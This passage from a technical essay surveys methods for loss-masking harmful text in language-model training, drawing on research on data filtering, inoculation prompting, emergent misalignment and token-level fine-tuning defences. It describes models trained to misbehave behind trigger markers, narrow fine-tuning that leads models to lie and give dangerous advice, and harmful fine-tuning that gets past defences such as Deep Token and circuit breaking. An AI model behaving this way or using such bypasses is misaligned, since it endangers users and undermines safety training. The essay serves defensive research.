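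Masking prevents drift, where a model's own reply gradually turns hostile, more effectively than it prevents the other routes to harmful text. It makes the model's own insults rarer, and the habit of continuing hostile text only affects how long the hostility lasts after an insult. But a model can drift without writing a sentence that the labeller would flag. A reply that grows steadily more sarcastic may consist entirely of mockery without offensive words, which stayed in the training loss because it was never masked.

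### Would the model have continued anyway?

One objection is that language models continue whatever they are given, so the loss on following text adds nothing. The best evidence for this comes from models that had seen very little of the harmful material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents on biology topics that serve as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the final stage, which lowered the share dropped there to 4.96%.

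The filter dropped whole documents, so the models were trained on neither the harmful passages nor the text that followed them. They are therefore a reasonable stand-in for a model that could not have learned from its training data to continue harmful text. Attackers would also struggle to teach them the missing facts. After fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models still answered fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered model.

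O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the models could use dangerous information from the prompt. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The tested models were given only the question in the closed-book version, and the abstract as well in the open-book version. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, reports in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions but nearly matched the unfiltered model on the open-book ones. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because the best performance draws on both the model's own knowledge and the prompt.

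The objection is therefore right about information already in the prompt. A model can use dangerous material there without having trained on it, so masking can't prevent this either. But the test only required the models to choose answers contained in the abstract, which is a reading task. A longer version of the paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), notes that a model with a search tool probably offers limited extra help, because a person could use the tool directly. That argument holds only while the model doesn't go beyond what the search found.

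A model trained with masking could supply what the prompt leaves out, such as the explanation that followed the poison's masked name. A model trained on filtered data can't, because neither its training data nor the prompt contains that explanation. A direct test would give each model the first half of a passage and score its continuation. O'Brien and colleagues scored only multiple-choice answers, and their models had no instruction tuning, so their results don't show how large the difference would be.

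The objection is stronger for abuse. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, from propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. They suspect that filtering works well only on knowledge. As part of their case, they tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content and then tuned for safety. These models remained vulnerable to prompts filled with examples of the unwanted behaviour, which suggests that a model can pick up a harmful pattern from its context even when its training data contained little harmful content.

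Training still changes how often a model continues abuse. In experiments by Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 continued toxic prompts with toxic text much more often after further training on toxic documents than after further training on non-toxic ones. The loss on text after masked insults could account for only part of a gap like that, because the toxic documents also trained the model to start abuse. Learning to continue abuse probably makes a model do more often what it would sometimes do anyway, while learning to continue text about dangerous subjects can give it knowledge it would otherwise lack.

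### Does the habit stay tied to harmful contexts?

The model would probably mock people mostly after an insult. Whenever it trains on a jeer that follows an insult, the insult is in its context, so it can learn to mock people after an insult without learning to mock them in general.

Some developers use the same effect deliberately in a technique called inoculation prompting. They fine-tune a model on examples of bad behaviour, each preceded by an instruction asking for that behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows much less of it when the instruction is absent. A masked insult might work as an accidental inoculation prompt for the hostile text after it. If so, masking the insult would contain the habit better than deleting it, since deletion leaves the jeer following an innocent photograph of bread. However, anyone could still trigger the habit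 by typing an insult.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* is the closest test of containment that involves a loss mask. The researchers added a marker token to the vocabulary of a base model with 120 billion parameters and wrote 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents described AI systems that cause harm in a special mode, which the marker announces, and behave well outside it. They trained the model on these documents, then on 200,000 ordinary conversations, and finally on 18,447 examples of risky advice with the marker in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). They masked the marker at every stage but kept the harmful text after it in the loss, as happens when a labeller misses an elaboration.

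On prompts without the marker, this model ended up much safer than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. The two had behaved equally well on such prompts before they were fine-tuned on risky advice, so the gap opened only during that fine-tuning. The masked model also kept slightly more general ability, and it learned harmless traits from the same data, such as answering in German, about as readily as the unmasked one.

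Predicting the marker may have taught the unmasked model to expect the special mode even when nothing in the prompt called for it. This would fit the distinction between entering and continuing, but the researchers say the mechanism is poorly understood. When they put the marker back into the system prompt, misbehaviour returned to about the level of a model that had never trained on the documents, so the training had suppressed the behaviour only when the marker was absent.

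The model also gave misaligned answers without the marker when system prompts hinted at the special mode in ordinary English. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to requests for advice and on six broader tests.

| Model and system prompt | Risky advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Masked marker, plain prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Masked marker, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
| Masked marker, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
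| Masked marker, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| No documents about the marker, plain prompt | 49% | 41% |

Before the model was trained on risky advice, all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2%. The model had already trained on many documents in which AI systems caused harm, so these low rates are mild evidence against the habit spreading. However, those documents repeatedly described the harm as part of a special mode, which forum threads don't do.

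A marker is also an unusually distinctive cue because it appears in no other text, whereas insults share their words and tone with satire, banter and heated but fair argument. If a behaviour learned after an invented token can also appear after the word "sandbox", a behaviour learned after insults could plausibly appear after sharp criticism.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, confined the harmful behaviour more tightly by giving their token its meaning before the harmful training. They trained only the token's own entries in the vocabulary, using about a thousand matched pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and withdrew it before deployment. After inoculation with an English prompt, between 12% and 32% of answers were misaligned when a user typed that prompt. With the token, the figure was at most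 8%. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method also hides the behaviour rather than deleting it.

Their method failed on harassment, the task closest to the baking thread. They scored harassment from 0 to 1 in the replies of Google's Gemma model to the English prompt or something close to it. The score was 0.13 for the original model, 0.59 after harmful fine-tuning without inoculation and 0.54 after harmful fine-tuning with the token. Harassment may be harder to confine to one context than risky advice, although a failure of one method on one task doesn't establish that.

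### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it misbehave broadly, an effect known as emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. Their models learned to write insecure code, then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when nobody had mentioned code, according to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that the training data framed as educational. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect from risky financial data, which raised the rate of misaligned answers by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0 to 40.7%.

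Training on the text after a masked span should spread harmful behaviour less than fine-tuning on insecure code does. The insecure code answered ordinary programming requests, so the model learned to begin harmful behaviour from a harmless context, whereas the insult is always in context when the model learns to predict the jeer. The code was also the assistant's own reply. Dubiński and colleagues describe one interpretation of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training gives the assistant a broadly bad character. A jeer from a stranger on a forum is weaker evidence about the assistant's character. Finally, every example in the original fine-tuning set was insecure, while hostile text after masked spans is scattered through a large body of ordinary writing.

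Dubiński and colleagues tested dilution by mixing insecure code with harmless conversations. On the standard test questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

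GPT-4o showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A cue this weak can bring out behaviour that a standard test misses.

In pretraining, the text that follows a harmful passage is heavily diluted by other data and comes with a strong cue, the harmful passage itself. By analogy with the results of Dubiński and colleagues, a model that learned from this text should appear well behaved on ordinary prompts and misbehave mainly when harmful text is in the context. The analogy is loose because they fine-tuned finished chat models, whereas pretraining shapes a model before it has any character as an assistant.

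Pretraining might also influence where later misbehaviour appears. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment from narrow fine-tuning spreads broadly but unevenly across test questions. The pretrained model's activations on a question alone partly predicted how well aligned the answers to it would be after the fine-tuning. Hostile following text might therefore change the starting point for later training, even if it caused no visible misbehaviour at first, but nobody seems to have tested this.

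### What post-training does to the habit

After pretraining, developers train a model on conversations so that it acts as an assistant, and often train it to refuse dangerous requests. This probably weakens the habit of continuing harmful text in ordinary chat. When a user's message contains an insult, the model has many examples of courteous replies to draw on. As described earlier, the SLUNG models kept their good tradeoff after instruction tuning, but that result averages over toxic and harmless prompts.

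However, ordinary conversations contain few harmful passages, and by the formula for the ideal prediction, training at one context affects another only through averaging. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues, even after 10,000 conversations. A habit of continuing harmful text could survive post-training in the same way, since its cue, a harmful passage, is also missing from most of the training conversations.

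Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, can add new cues for misaligned behavior. In one experiment in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, researchers rewarded models for giving risky advice and obeying formatting instructions in the same reply. When they added formatting instructions to the test questions, misalignment rose even without the marker. It barely rose for models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting.

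Post-training aimed directly at harmful contexts does more. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when they resemble those for the unwanted subject. Filtered models that also had this training were less likely to answer the open-book questions correctly, even though the prompt contained the answer. If the method worked as well on other harmful text, it would interrupt a continuation regardless of how the passage entered the context. Training a model on safe recoveries from harmful text has a similar aim, but teaches the model what to write instead.

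Circuit breaking is easy to undo in a model whose weights are public. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective, and none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood harmful fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking therefore suits developers who keep their weights private and can check inputs and outputs for harmful text.

Exposure to harmful text may make later safety training more effective. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which safety-tuned models that had trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate through the prompt than those that had trained on unfiltered data. One proposed reason is that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. Masking preserves some of that understanding, which is an advantage for abusive text, but it may also leave the model with a habit of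 continuing such text, which post-training would need to correct. No published comparison shows which effect is larger.

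## Choosing which following tokens to mask or penalise

Post-training has trouble correcting a model's habit of continuing harmful text, because ordinary conversations seldom contain the kind of text that triggers it. A developer can instead try to prevent the habit by also masking some of the text that follows a harmful passage. In the baking thread, the mask should also cover the jeer about next week's loaf, but not the advice about the oven. The jeer looks harmless on its own, so a rule for extending the mask needs information beyond the jeer's words.

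| Rule | Input | Tokens it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Positions of the masked spans | The next k tokens after each span |
| To the next break | Positions of the spans and of paragraph or document ends | Everything up to the break |
| Prefix scoring | Each segment together with all the text before it | Segments where the text so far looks unsafe |
| Influence | The gradient of the loss on each token | Tokens that make harmful output more likely when the model trains on them |
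| Loss difference | Each token's probability under two other models | Tokens that a harmful model predicts much better than a useful one |

Nobody appears to have tested these rules specifically on the text after masked spans. The evidence comes from methods that pick out harmful tokens anywhere in a text, and most of it concerns fine-tuning.

### A fixed number of tokens

The simplest rule is to mask the same number of tokens after every masked span, whatever those tokens contain. Rathi and Radford's spreading step instead adds a neighbouring token only if a medical feature activates on it.

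To count the tokens affected, suppose a corpus of a million tokens in which the labeller flags 1%, in 500 spans of 20 tokens each. Suppose also that 60% of the first 20 tokens after a span continue the harmful theme, as in the earlier example, and that the share drops to 20% over the next 80 tokens. These shares are invented. The count also assumes that no window runs into another span or past the end of its document.

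| Window after each span | Tokens masked in total | Harmful following tokens masked | Harmless following tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 (1%) | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 20,000 (2%) | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 60,000 (6%) | 14,000 | 36,000 |

Widening the window from 0 to 20 tokens masks three harmful tokens for every two harmless ones, but widening it from 20 to 100 masks only one harmful token for every four harmless ones.

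A fixed window achieves less than the table suggests, even if the total of 6% seems acceptable. Like random masking, it leaves the ideal prediction unchanged, because it masks hostile and helpful replies alike. If the labeller catches nine insults in ten, the replies to the tenth still teach the model to continue insults 60% of the time. Masking only the harmful replies to the nine caught insults would lower the ideal rate to 13%, because the harmless replies would stay in the loss.

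A window can also cover the wrong tokens. The jeer in the baking thread is just under 20 tokens long, so a window of 20 would happen to cover it and leave most of the advice unmasked. If the fourth member had posted before the third, the same window would mask the advice and leave much of the jeer in the loss.

Two fine-tuning experiments show the drawbacks of choosing which tokens to mask by position. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned chat model with a deliberately harmful one. The fine-tuned model's predictions moved furthest towards the harmful model's in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal would normally begin. When they masked the first five tokens of every training response, the model became safer but worse at the task it was learning, because the opening of a harmless response also carries useful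 information. They also found large shifts later in the response, which a mask on the opening would miss.

Deep Token, an older defence, holds the model close to its original predictions mainly in the first five tokens of each response. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) reports that harmful training examples with a longer, safe-sounding opening got past this defence, which also hindered ordinary learning. After fine-tuning on a mixture of mostly school mathematics problems, the Deep Token model solved 8% of the test problems, compared with about 35% for most of the other methods.

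### Masking to the end of the paragraph or document

A developer can avoid choosing a number of tokens by masking everything up to the next paragraph break. This suits long prose, where a paragraph tends to keep to one subject. It doesn't help in a forum thread, where each post is its own paragraph, so the jeer that follows is left unmasked. The rule fails in the same way for dangerous instructions, which often put each step in a separate paragraph.

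Masking to the end of the document catches every elaboration, but it also masks a lot of other text. Suppose the million tokens above form 500 documents of 2,000 tokens. If each document contains one masked span at a random place, the rule masks about half of the corpus. If instead a fifth of the documents contain five spans each, it masks about 17%. Harmful passages probably cluster in this way, so the lower figure is more realistic.

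This rule also defeats the purpose of masking. If every token after the span is masked, no later loss sends a gradient back to the span, and the model learns exactly what it would have learned if the developer had cut the document off at the first flagged word. Cutting the document would also save compute. The rule would also remove every rebuke and correction that follows the span, along with the kind of following text that taught Masked SLUNG to recognise toxicity.

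A fixed window has the same problem to a lesser degree. The words straight after an insult probably depend on it more than later words do, so even a short window may remove the text that teaches the model most about the insult.

### Scoring each segment with everything before it

"Then do it again" can follow a harassment tip or a piano scale, and a labeller needs the preceding text to tell the two cases apart. *Shape it Up!* introduces STAR-DSS, a method that uses such a labeller, for companies that fine-tune a safe chat model on data their customers upload. The labeller is a guardrail model, a language model trained to judge whether a conversation is safe. The researchers give it the user's prompt and the first five tokens of the response, then the prompt and the first ten, and so on. Each time, they turn its scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability V that the text so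 far is safe.

Each group of five tokens is a chunk, and every token in it has the loss

V × CE + (1 − V) × λ × KL

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions at that position and those of the original safe model, and λ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.5. When V is near 1, the model trains normally. When V is near 0, the CE term almost disappears and the KL term pulls the model back towards the safe model's predictions. If λ were 0, the method would be a loss mask with weights between 0 and 1.

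The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on a dataset of only harmful responses. The table shows the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that GPT-4o judged safe. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Fine-tuning method | Safe responses on AdvBench | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.2% | 47.5% |
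| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.3% | 47.2% |
| Dropping examples the guardrail flags | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Deep Token | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| STAR-DSS | 89.4% | 47.3% |

This dataset contained nothing worth learning, so the result mostly shows that the KL term can keep a model from changing much. A more realistic test mixed nine parts mathematics problems with one part harmful examples and one part safe responses to harmful requests. STAR-DSS scored 97.5% on AdvBench, slightly above the 94.2% from dropping flagged examples, and both models learned the mathematics about equally well. Dropping whole examples works well when harmful and harmless text are in different examples.

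Prefix scoring has a much larger advantage when one example contains both harmful and harmless text. The researchers added a sentence to the end of each harmful response claiming that it contained nothing harmful. One guardrail then passed 34% of the harmful examples, up from 3%, and the model trained on the examples it passed scored 14.8% on AdvBench. STAR-DSS scored between 81.5% and 86.9% against a misleading suffix, depending on the chunk size. The suffix could raise the guardrail's scores only for chunks near the end, after the guardrail had already flagged the harmful ones.

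After a masked span, the score should recover once the harm is over. V rates all the text so far, so an insult could keep the score low through the baking advice and cause the method to mask that too. The researchers wrote a response that refused, then turned to hacking a bank's database, then refused again. The score fell sharply at the hacking and rose again at the second refusal. This suggests prefix scoring may spare condemnations that a word-based labeller would mask. The researchers did not score anything like helpful advice after abuse.

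The researchers also derive an upper limit on how harmful a model can become under STAR-DSS. The limit is the harmfulness of the original model, plus a term for how far the new model has drifted from it, plus the guardrail's miss rate on the type of harmful chunk it misses most often. The last term is the weak point, because the guardrail can miss elaborations written in clean words. If it always passes a jeer like the one about next week's loaf, the miss rate is 1 and the limit no longer constrains how harmful the model can become.

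One test of STAR-DSS comes close to measuring harmful continuation. Models received a harmful request followed by the start of a reply that agreed to help. The original model often continued with the harmful answer, while the STAR-DSS model from the mixed-data test refused. That model had also trained on safe responses to harmful requests, which may explain part of the difference. The test doesn't fully measure harmful continuation because the prompts contained an agreement to help but little harmful material.

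STAR-DSS is a fine-tuning method. A developer would have to change it for pretraining, because its KL term needs a model that is already safe and guardrails judge replies to a user rather than web pages. Scoring is also slow. The smaller guardrail took 0.43 minutes on eight GPUs to score 100 harmful examples at five-token intervals. At that rate, a million short examples would take about three days.

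### Scoring tokens by their influence on harmful output

Another approach looks at what training on a token does to the model. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, estimate whether training on each token makes toxic output more likely. They start with pairs of prompts and completions from RealToxicityPrompts and compute two average gradients, one that raises the probability of the toxic completions (g_tox) and one that raises the probability of the harmless completions (g_safe). The score of token xᵢ is, in effect,

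Sᵢ = (g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The last factor is the direction in which training on the token moves the parameters. H approximates the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for some directions changing the model's predictions much more than others. A token scores highly if learning to predict it also makes toxic completions more likely. Subtracting g_safe removes most of the score that common words and punctuation would otherwise get for helping the model predict every kind of text.

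The gradient depends on all the preceding text, so the same jeer can score high after an insult and low after a remark about a regular customer. Coalson and colleagues used toxic completions of both toxic and harmless prompts, so their score reflects both starting toxic text and continuing it. A developer who cared only about continuing could use only toxic prompts and compare their toxic and harmless completions.

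To choose tokens, Coalson and colleagues:

1. mark those in the top 1% of scores;
2. rank the documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high those tokens score;
3. work down the ranking, selecting each marked token and one neighbour on either side;
4. stop when the selected tokens reach 2% of the corpus.

Neighbouring tokens matter because harm usually spans several words. In a test on the open model Pythia-410M, 43% of prompts drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 when no neighbours were included, 9% when one on each side was included and 45% when two were. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the wider window took in too much harmless text. The 2% cap probably contributed, since neighbours count towards it and a wider window leaves room for fewer high-scoring tokens. The window test also gives an average toxicity of 0.24 for the one-token setting, but their main results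 give 0.135 for the same model, so at least one figure may be a misprint. The test covers only one or two tokens around a harmful word, so it can't show how far a mask should extend into the next sentence.

IF-Guide then penalises the selected tokens. It keeps the ordinary loss on all other tokens and adds λ log p for each selected one, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the loss falls as p falls. Coalson and colleagues set λ to 1. They trained models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and measured the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. These are the results for Pythia-1B.

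| Training method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8% | 33.5% | 18.7 |
| Dropping toxic documents | 51.3% | 20.1% | 18.6 |
| IF-Guide | 10.1% | 2.9% | 22.2 |

The figures for toxic prompts are the most relevant to harmful continuation. A model trained without the documents that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, flagged as toxic still gave toxic continuations to about half of these prompts, even though Detoxify also scored the outputs. IF-Guide cut this to a tenth. However, IF-Guide also used Detoxify to choose the toxic examples behind its influence scores, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what Detoxify detects. Coalson and colleagues also scored the same outputs with a classifier for subtler hostility, such as stereotyping, which is closer to a jeer in clean words. By that measure, the rate on toxic prompts fell only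 from 77.5% to 30.5%.

The method raised perplexity on ordinary web text by 19% and lowered accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage from 50.9% to 46.4%. Penalising more tokens makes performance much worse. On Pythia-410M, raising the cap on penalised tokens from 2% to 2.5% of the corpus increased perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. Applying the method in a later round of training raised perplexity by at most 0.5%.

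Influence scores can also be wrong. Coalson and colleagues still found high-scoring documents unrelated to toxicity, such as pages of repeated tokens. Scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on one GPU. They cut this to 7.5 hours by using a 160-million-parameter model and faster arithmetic. The small model's scores worked nearly as well, but the researchers consider the method impractical for corpora of trillions of tokens.

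### Comparing a harmful model with a useful one

The method that Li and colleagues propose, called TOSS, needs no gradients. They fine-tune two copies of a safe chat model, one on harmful requests with harmful answers and one on ordinary useful examples. The score of a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two copies give it:

S = log (p_harmful / p_useful)

If the harmful copy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the useful copy gives it 0.02, the token's score is ln(0.2/0.02), or about 2.3. TOSS ranks all tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%. Both copies use the preceding text as context, so the next step of a dangerous procedure can score highly even in plain words. A refusal should score low because the harmful copy gives it a low probability, so it would stay in the loss.

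TOSS will probably leave fragments of harmful sentences in training, since words like "of" and "with" are about equally likely under both copies of the model. The fixed 10% is also arbitrary, because it masks harmless text in a clean dataset and leaves some harmful text unmasked in a very harmful one.

Li and colleagues tested TOSS on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. The results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

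| Method | Preferred on harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | Preferred on ordinary tasks (SlimOrca) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking 10% of tokens at random | 65.0% | 48.0% |
| SEAL, which drops whole examples | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 68.9% |

TOSS-Pro adds the examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful copy's training data, retrains that copy and scores the tokens again. Random masking should have had little effect, yet it scored 65% on this safety test and 52.5% on another, which suggests that modest differences are unreliable. The gap between TOSS and random masking is too wide to dismiss for that reason. The percentages are relative to a model that ordinary fine-tuning had already made unsafe, so they don't give the share of harmful answers.

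As Li and colleagues masked more tokens, the models kept getting safer, but their usefulness first rose and then fell. On data with no openly harmful examples, TOSS did no better than SEAL on HEx-PHI.

TOSS also depends on how well the harmful copy is trained. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, cutting that copy's training set from 1,300 harmful examples to 500 lowered the result on harmful requests from about 70% to 43.8%, worse than not masking. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro, starting from the weaker copy, raised the result to 73.9%. A developer who wanted to catch jeers and other hostile replies would need to train the harmful copy on threads where such replies follow abuse, since a copy trained only on harmful answers to requests might not predict them.

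### Masking a following token or penalising it

The developer can mask or penalise each following token that a rule selects. Coalson and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that removal isn't enough, because a model may still learn from toxic content that removal leaves behind. Their evidence is an experiment in which they deleted whole documents. Deleting up to 10% of the corpus reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and deleting half reduced it by only a third while raising perplexity by 21%. But they chose those documents with an older influence score that they themselves call ineffective, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of removing the right tokens.

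Varying λ gives a better comparison, since IF-Guide with λ at 0 is ordinary loss masking. On Pythia-410M, masking the selected tokens reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 57.5% to 26%, with no measurable change in perplexity. Penalising them reduced the share to 9% but raised perplexity from 20.8 to 21.9. Coalson and colleagues don't split this comparison into toxic and non-toxic prompts, so we can't tell how much either choice reduced toxic continuations of toxic prompts.

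The formula for the ideal prediction helps explain the gap. A flagged token counts as zero if it is masked and as minus one if it is penalised with λ = 1, so under the penalty each flagged copy cancels one that the labeller missed. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 sentences after a masked sentence were harmful and 40 were harmless.

| Share of harmful next sentences caught | Learned continuation rate with a mask | Learned continuation rate with a penalty |
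|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 |

This is the best case for the penalty, because the arithmetic assumes that the missed sentences are like the caught ones. If the labeller catches open insults but misses mockery that contains no offensive words, the penalty pushes the model away from insults while the model still trains on the mockery at full weight. IF-Guide and prefix scoring are promising mainly because they might catch some of the mockery too.

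Flagging harmless text by mistake does more damage with a penalty than with a mask. If a labeller flags "Don't call a beginner an idiot", a mask only keeps the model from learning from that sentence, while a penalty trains it not to object to insults.

A penalty can also damage the model. When more than half the copies are flagged, the loss keeps falling without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. The gradient on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it stays near full strength even when the token is very unlikely. The unlikelihood loss in SLUNG is gentler because its gradient shrinks as p falls. When Coalson and colleagues raised λ above 1, their models began to repeat tokens endlessly and became more toxic than with no defence.

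Even a penalty that works teaches the model only what to avoid. Lowering one word's score spreads the lost probability over the other words in proportion to how likely they already are, and after an insult some of those may begin another insult. Sample outputs from IF-Guide models show a different problem. One model continued a prompt full of self-abuse with "Yet both men have found fame and fortune and success as well," which is harmless but has nothing to do with the prompt. STAR-DSS partly avoids this because its KL term trains the model to match the safe model's predictions at each unsafe position. In pretraining, where no safe model exists yet, the model can learn how to respond to an insult only from the harmless replies that remain in the loss.

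## Changing what the following text teaches

A developer can keep training on the text after a masked span, instead of masking or penalising it, and change what the model learns from it. The developer could cut the link between the following tokens and the masked ones, confine the learning to parameters that they later delete, or rewrite the following text.

### Stopping the gradient into masked tokens

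A stop-gradient operation can remove the gradients that the loss on the jeer sends back through attention into the insult. It passes a value forward unchanged, but the training algorithm treats that value as a constant. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, show how little code this takes. If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask of ones and zeros, the next layer receives

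m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The two terms add up to a, so the model's predictions don't change, but gradients flow back only where m is 1. To cut the link to the insult, a developer would apply the operation to the masked tokens' keys and values when later tokens attend to them.

The model predicts the first word after the span from the full stop that ends the insult, so the developer would also have to drop the loss on that word to close this route.

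Even with both routes closed, the model still processes the insult in the forward pass, so it can learn to continue it at the positions that predict the jeer. Based on Wu and colleagues' results with myopic training, a small model would probably keep most of this tendency and a larger one somewhat less.

Stopping these gradients also removes part of the benefit of masking, because they are the ones that most directly train the model to understand the insult. A model trained this way might recognise abuse a little less well and still continue it almost as often.

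Engineers already stop these gradients to speed up training that leaves unhelpful tokens out of the loss. A loss mask alone saves little time, because gradients from the remaining tokens spread back into the masked ones at the first attention block they reach. *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that masking 40% of tokens makes training only 1.2% faster for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The paper's system, Centrifuge, drops the gradients into the keys and values of the filtered tokens. It still uses those keys and values to compute the gradients for the remaining tokens' queries, because a simpler version that left them out failed to converge.

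With half of the tokens filtered, Centrifuge cut total training time by 18% to 35% on models with up to 40 billion parameters. Its training loss on mathematical text matched that of an ordinary loss mask. This shows that a developer can stop the gradients at a useful scale, and suggests that doing so may change little of what a model learns. These results aren't evidence about safety, because the filter selected tokens that contributed little to learning mathematics, and Chai and colleagues did not test harmful text. The time saved is also proportional to the share of tokens filtered, so a developer who masks 1% of a corpus would save almost no time.

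### Blocking attention to masked tokens

A developer can cut the link more completely by preventing the following tokens from attending to the masked ones. The developer would do this by extending the mask that already stops each token in a transformer from attending to later ones. The model would then predict the jeer without access to the insult, so it could not learn to connect them. As with stopped gradients, the first following word is an exception unless the developer drops its loss.

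Blocking attention to the insult also removes the context that masking keeps, so it is almost the same as deleting the insult, except that the model still processes it and the positions of the later tokens don't shift. The model therefore learns the jeer as a reply to the photograph, and it should recognise abuse about as poorly as Wang and colleagues' Low-risk Baseline did.

Removing harmful passages can also make the remaining harmless text less useful for training. Older methods that drop tokens during the forward pass, unlike the method of Chai and colleagues, produced models that were similar to or worse than those from ordinary training. Chai and colleagues attribute this to the missing context. Removal also takes away context, although its placeholders at least show the model that something is missing.

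### Learning harmful text in disposable parameters

Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced, trains a model on the harmful text but controls where in the network the learning happens. In its simplest form, the developer:

1. sets aside a small group of neurons in the feedforward blocks;
2. runs the whole model on every token as usual;
3. lets the loss on flagged tokens update only the neurons in that group;
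4. deletes the group after training.

Unlike a masked model, the model learns to write the insult. The developer relies on the deletion to take that ability away.

The method might also work on harmful text that the labeller misses, such as the jeer. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption, in which training on flagged text creates features in the disposable neurons that also help predict related text the labeller misses. This lowers the loss on that text and leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In the baking thread, neurons trained on insults would already predict hostility when the model reaches the third post. The rest of the network would therefore learn less from the jeer, and deleting those neurons would remove much of the habit.

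Cloud and colleagues found several signs of absorption. They trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of its hidden states. Tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento also became associated with that dimension without being routed there. They then routed 20 virology tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to chosen neurons in a model with 700 million parameters. After they deleted those neurons, repaired the model on ordinary text and retrained it on two virology examples, its loss was 0.18 higher than before on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The virology increase was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation. The method had therefore affected words around the flagged ones, as it would need to do for elaborations that contain no flagged words.

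Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They reserve 64 feedforward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in each block. For examples labelled harmful, SGTM computes the gradients normally but sets them to zero for all unreserved parameters before the update. For some examples labelled harmless, it switches off the reserved parameters in the forward pass, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All remaining text, including harmful text that the labeller missed, trains the whole model.

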